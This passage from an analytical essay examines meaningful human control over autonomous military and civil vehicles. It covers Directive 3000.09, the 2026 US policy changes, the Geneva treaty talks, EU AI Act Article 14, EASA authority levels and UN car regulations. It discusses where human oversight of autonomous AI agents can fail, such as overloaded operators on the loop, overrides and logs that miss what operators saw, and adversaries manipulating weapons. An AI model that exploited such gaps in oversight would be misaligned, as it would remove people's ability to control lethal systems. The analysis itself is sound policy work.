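Defenders of automation reply that critics overlook the control people exercise before a weapon fires, when they design and test it, write the rules of engagement (the orders about when force is allowed), choose the area and decide to launch. A British minister made an early version of this argument in a June 2013 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), saying that some defensive weapons could operate automatically but a person always set the parameters. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that NATO's procedures for choosing and approving targets can preserve control even if nobody takes part in the final attack. Hepworth and colleagues add that because such a chain of decisions always exists, a chain of responsibility does too.

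The reply is right that control can come early. Much of the X-62A's safety in a head-on pass came from the planners who set the minimum distance. But a chain of decisions does not guarantee that anyone in it understood enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, following the war crimes lawyer Dan Saxon, list what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can follow the law in that particular place, how much supervision it needs, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have been trained. Even if a procedure requires a general to assess all of this, a busy general may do it badly.

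Time is the other difficulty. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier decisions cannot substitute for control during use, and that militaries may need to design and use these systems at human speed. The situation has little time to change when someone switches on a missile-defence gun as a missile approaches, but a weapon that searches for hours may find a school bus on a road that was empty at launch. Early control therefore seems adequate if the situation can't change much between the last human decision and the strike, and limits on area and duration prevent such changes. Designers who want longer missions need either a later human decision or software that responds to changes as the commander would. Such software brings back the problem of proving what a learned system will do.

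### Whether automation makes force more precise

Another defence is that the benefits justify some loss of human control. The US government argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons that automated targeting functions can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately, with less risk to civilians. Tired and frightened people make terrible mistakes in war, and in a narrower setting Auto GCAS has saved lives by taking control from the pilot.

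Accuracy, though, can mean hitting the aim point or choosing the right target. A guided weapon that lands within a metre of its aim point is precise even if the aim point is an ambulance. Automation has a good record of hitting the aim point, but an autonomous weapon must also choose the right target, which depends on recognising what is there. Auto GCAS avoids this problem because an aircraft should never hit the ground.

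If machines did prove better at identifying targets, the disagreement would become one about values. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system can achieve worthy goals efficiently and still be outside meaningful human control. Someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths would reply that insisting on control then leads to more of them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* offers a partial solution, since it holds that meaningful control does not imply that human judgement is always better than the machine's. People could delegate the identification and keep the decisions about where, when and why to attack, as long as someone understood the machine well enough to be accountable for delegating. No published evidence from combat shows how often keeping human control conflicts with reducing civilian deaths.

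### What an assurance case for control would have to show

The main claim of a safety case is that the risk is acceptable. A case for human control would need to show that named people govern what the system does, within stated conditions, and can fairly be held responsible for it. A vehicle can satisfy one claim and fail the other. Hobbs and Li similarly write that people can use a system safely but not ethically. For example, a very reliable armed aircraft that nobody understands might have a good accident record even though no one is in control of it. The pilot of an old jet with no automation has full control but is less likely to return safely.

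Hepworth and colleagues identify four elements common to earlier definitions of meaningful control: an informed and trained operator, a means of intervening with enough time to use it, a predictable and reliable system, and accountability over the system's whole life. Together with tracking and tracing, these suggest the sub-claims below, though no regulator has adopted such a list.

| Sub-claim | Evidence a reviewer might ask for | Why it might still fail |
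|---|---|---|
| The system responds to the reasons that matter | Paired tests that change one relevant fact, such as replacing a fighter with an airliner, and others that change only the cloud behind it | The testers left out a reason that matters in the field |
| A named person understands the system | The person predicts what it will do in new situations before seeing the result | An update changes its behaviour after the test |
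| That person can judge a proposed action in time | Unannounced wrong cues under a realistic workload | The person's information comes from the same faulty sensor |
| The person is free to refuse | Records of refusals and of how superiors treated them | Refusing is allowed on paper but harms careers |
| Earlier decisions still hold at the moment of use | Limits on targets, area and duration, with tests that the system obeys them | The situation changes within the limits |
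| Investigators can find out who decided what | Logs of cues, approvals and software versions, tried out on a staged incident | The logs record the button press but not what the person saw |

The prediction test is probably the most informative for learned agents, and it is fairly easy to run. A safety pilot could watch the first half of a recorded run and predict what the agent will do next, or at least which moves it will not make. A pilot who does no better than chance may still be an excellent backup in an emergency, but could hardly claim to understand the agent.

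The case would also have to state which function it covers. Evidence that a pilot can stop an agent from flying into the ground supports a claim about control of the flight path, and a reviewer should not let the developer reuse it to support a claim about control of a weapon.

A safety case and a case for human control can also favor different designs. As an agent improves, needless takeovers may come to cause more accidents than necessary ones prevent, and the safety case would then support removing the override. Removing it would weaken the case for human control, which would need evidence that someone else understands the system and can answer for it, perhaps the officer who sets the operating area and rules or the engineer who approves each software version.

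## What military policy and civil law require

Existing rules already require some of the evidence that a case for human control would need. How much they require depends largely on whether the vehicle is armed, because different bodies write the rules for weapons, aircraft and cars.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, governs how the Pentagon develops, tests and uses weapons that find or attack targets with some independence. It excludes unarmed vehicles, so the X-62A flights with simulated weapons appear to fall outside it. It would become relevant if the Air Force put such an AI agent into a real weapon.

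The rules that apply depend mainly on who selects the target.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Once activated, it attacks only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | A fighter whose agent flies and tracks while the pilot picks the target |
| Autonomous | Once activated, it can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator | An uncrewed fighter that searches an area and attacks whatever matches a profile |
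| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon whose operator can end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs | The same fighter, with someone able to call off each attack in time |

A weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if its software finds, identifies and ranks targets and chooses when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to attack. A pilot who follows an agent's cues, as in the Gripen tests, would therefore probably be using a semi-autonomous weapon. The definition does not depend on how carefully the pilot examined the cue.

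A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers them.

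### Two approvals and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding, or operational use. Before development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it after examining the design and test plans. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the officials examine test results and a completed legal review.

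Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at objects, not people. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt.

An override therefore helps a developer avoid the review only if the weapon is also defensive and aimed at objects. An uncrewed fighter that searched for enemy aircraft would need both approvals, even if its operator had an excellent override. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both in cases of urgent military need, but the directive's general testing requirements still apply.

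A weapon needs new approvals if changes to its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings take it beyond what officials approved. For a learned agent, somebody has to decide how much retraining requires a new approval. The X-62A's engineers reprogrammed their agents almost daily, and three senior officials could not review every version. For smaller changes after the initial operational tests, the directive calls for further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. These requirements conflict when a fix is urgent, because every retest delays it.

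### Ending an attack, and proving that people can judge it

Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete each attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator. It may therefore have to stop itself, much as the X-62A's safety trips disconnect an agent without waiting for the pilot. This ability is valuable when an enemy has jammed the radio link.

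Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, noted that the limit on area was new, since the 2012 version had limited only the duration of attacks. He considered "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure", the word it replaced. The newer wording is more realistic, since no finite number of tests can ensure anything. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, so a team that has run a few dozen test attacks without a failure might claim to have enough.

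The directive requires more than a working override. Before fielding, the reviewers must verify that developers have demonstrated that the weapon's displays, procedures and training let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. The displays must clearly distinguish the operator's actions from the system's. The armed service must also certify that its operators have the necessary training.

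However, the reviewers decide what counts as a demonstration. The need for flexibility may be a reason not to set one level of judgment for every weapon, but it does not explain why developers are not required to propose a measure for their own weapon, such as the share of wrong targets that operators approve under a realistic workload. Without such a measure, a rehearsed demonstration might pass. Semi-autonomous weapons do not go through the senior review, so nobody at that level checks whether a pilot is really judging an agent's cues.

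The directive does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can meet the directive's requirement for human judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to use a weapon that then operates autonomously. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that, contrary to several news reports, American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Tan reads the directive as meaning that, in practice, the US does not currently authorise offensive ones, but notes that the Pentagon has not said so directly.

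### The 2026 order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this was the directive's first fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so the requirements above may have changed.

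The memorandum favours faster adoption of AI but also requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor on the loop could satisfy that definition. However, the definition sets no time limit, and corrective action is much less useful after a strike than before one.

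A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary that he feared a hurried revision would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to use their judgement, and that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new version would prevent this and whether allies knew which autonomous weapons were in or passing through their territory. He did not object to revising the directive as such, and an annual review could also make it stricter.

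### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The new edition describes current practice as human in the loop, in which a person initiates actions, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

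In the terms used for the X-62A, this would move people from in the loop to on the loop for some targeting decisions. An action could then go ahead because an overloaded operator had not stopped it.

The same edition warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for following the laws of war, and gives more attention to limiting civilian harm. It acknowledges that AI-enhanced decisions need clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

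Asked about the change, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be consistent with the doctrine, because it describes present practice and the new chapter is about the future. But it is a stronger commitment than the one in Directive 3000.09, and its meaning depends on which decisions are "critical". It also covers only AI, while the directive also permits defensive guns that select incoming missiles with conventional software under a person's supervision.

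### The Senate committee's text

Shortly afterwards, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put more precise requirements into law. It finished its draft of the annual defense bill on 10 June. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spell out what a weapon must have:

- supervision by human operators, and a way for them to intervene or end an attack
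- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The records would help investigators work out who decided what. The directive addresses this only through a general requirement that the technology be auditable. The draft would also write the senior reviews into law, so that the Pentagon could not drop them by revising its own directive. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a further clause that would in effect ban AI from applying lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The committee took much of the text from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and some from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

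Most items on the list concern what the weapon must allow people to do. The evidence would come from the draft's testing criteria and from the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected against enemies that adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. An incident repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records could eventually show how often operators catch a mistake.

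The text is not law. The House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The version that the House committee approved would have the Pentagon update its own directive, with fewer specific requirements and more discretion. A week before the House vote, Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate bill because of the war in Iran, not its rules on AI. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still considered the final bill's future uncertain, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on it. Even if negotiators drop the autonomous weapons text, it could return next year, since its main sponsors are Democrats and their party will control both chambers.

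### The treaty talks in Geneva

International rules are further from being agreed. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. A group of government experts began working in 2024 on the elements of a possible instrument. In its drafts, the group proposed prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting others, and called for human judgement and control suited to the context. Its mandate did not specify whether the instrument would be legally binding.

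The convention's review conference in November 2026 could have turned this work into treaty negotiations, as Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed. According to Khaama Press, which drew on Reuters, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Under the consensus rule, one objection would have blocked negotiations.

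The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The states have agreed to develop an instrument and not just its elements, which is a real change. But they have not agreed to be bound by it, and the states that blocked negotiations in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

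The Red Cross regretted the outcome and urged governments to act on a resolution that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The gap between 163 and around 100 suggests that many governments favour an instrument but are less committed to quick, binding rules. The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, so supporters could try to avoid the veto by negotiating a treaty outside the convention, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would be free not to join.

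### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes. Its main rule on supervision, Article 14, covers "high-risk" civil systems. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The article lists what these people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

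- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly, and ignore or reverse it
- stop the system, with a button or in a similar way, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 requires much more than an override. Uber's safety driver had an override, but the software gave her no early sign that it was having difficulty classifying what it had detected. But Article 14 sets no test of whether people can carry out the oversight it describes. The provider must assess the oversight measures in the system's technical documents, and the organisation that uses the system must assign competent, trained people with the authority to act. A provider could meet the letter of these duties with a sound design and a good manual, without timing how quickly anyone responds.

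Under the original timetable, the high-risk duties applied from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, and the European Parliament and member states took up the proposal in 2026.

These dates matter less for aircraft and cars because Article 14 does not apply to them directly. The Act leaves them under their own safety laws and requires the Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws. EASA, the aviation agency, has responded with proposals on trustworthy AI, which are therefore more important to an aircraft maker than the Act's deadlines.

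### EASA's levels of human authority

EASA classifies AI by how much authority people keep over it. Its 2024 guidance gives six levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Human authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers and analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the human's decisions | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions that the human directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the human's supervision | Partial |
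| 3A | Decides and acts, and the human steps in when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

An agent like the X-62A's would probably belong at 2B, since it chooses its own moves while a pilot watches. It should not count as 3A, because the safety pilot does not wait for an alert. The levels depend on the role the design gives the human. A drowsy pilot has the same authority on paper as an alert one, so the classification alone is not evidence that a pilot can use that authority.

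EASA's guidance includes objectives on how people and AI share information and recover from errors, but it does not legally bind companies. The binding certification rule for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302, is older and applies to all cockpit equipment. It requires the manufacturer to show that qualified, trained crews can safely perform their tasks with the equipment. Manufacturers normally do this partly by having pilots use the equipment in a simulator or in flight, and regulators can observe. The FAA has an equivalent rule.

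This rule requires evidence about people more directly than Article 14 does. But it protects passengers only if the tests include the failures that crews will face, and Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX did not.

### UN rules for supervised and driverless cars

Many countries, including those of the EU, approve new types of car under regulations written at the UN. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no official approves the design before sale.

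UN Regulation 79 limits how much force a driver needs on the steering wheel to override lane-keeping. An engineer can check this with a force gauge, but the test doesn't measure the driver's attention. Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, covers more capable assistance systems that still need constant supervision. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, through signs such as the hands and eyes, and escalate its warnings if not. The manufacturer must document how this works, undergo an audit and tests for the approval authority, and report on safety after sale. These requirements provide evidence that the car detects inattention, but its monitoring might not identify drivers like the 21 in Victor and colleagues' experiments who hit an object while looking straight at it.

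Regulation 157 covers systems that drive on motorways while the driver does something else. The car must check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. When it needs the driver to take over, it issues a request, and if nobody responds within about ten seconds, it begins a safe stop. Ten seconds would have been enough for a typical driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, but not for the slowest. The automatic stop covers those drivers, so a slow response is less dangerous than in a car that relies on human supervision.

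Most of the evidence about people does not apply to driverless vehicles, because they have no driver. The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and the UN forum took up a draft regulation for automated driving systems in 2026. Under the draft, the maker would have to present a safety case, pass an audit of its safety management and report on its vehicles in service. Any remote staff who support the vehicles would need the same scrutiny as a driver if the safety case depended on them.

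### Who has to produce the evidence

In both military and civil practice, the organisation that wants the vehicle produces most of the evidence that people can control it, but the reviewers differ. Aircraft makers must convince a separate authority that has no stake in the product. Car makers must do the same in countries that use the UN approval system, but face no such review before sale in the United States. For an American weapon, the armed service and its contractors produce the evidence, and senior officials of the same department review it. The operational test office is more independent, but it is also part of the Pentagon.

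On paper, Directive 3000.09 is stricter than Article 14 or Regulation 79 because developers must demonstrate that operators can exercise judgment, not merely give them the means to do so. Civil aviation rules require a similar demonstration and add an outside regulator. The directive's requirement is harder to test, however, because people may disagree about whether an operator judged a target well, whereas testers can count how many pilots recover the aircraft in a cockpit test.

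An outside regulator is not a complete safeguard either, because it may see only the evidence a company gives it. Boeing did not tell the FAA how slowly its test pilot had responded in the simulator. The Pentagon's reviewers also depend on the evidence they are given unless they can order their own tests.

No rule described here generally requires developers to measure how often people miss unexpected failures, or to publish the result. Post-sale reports under Regulation 171 and the Senate's proposed incident repository could supply some of the data. But they would include only failures that somebody noticed, and an operator who unknowingly approves a wrong target would not report it.
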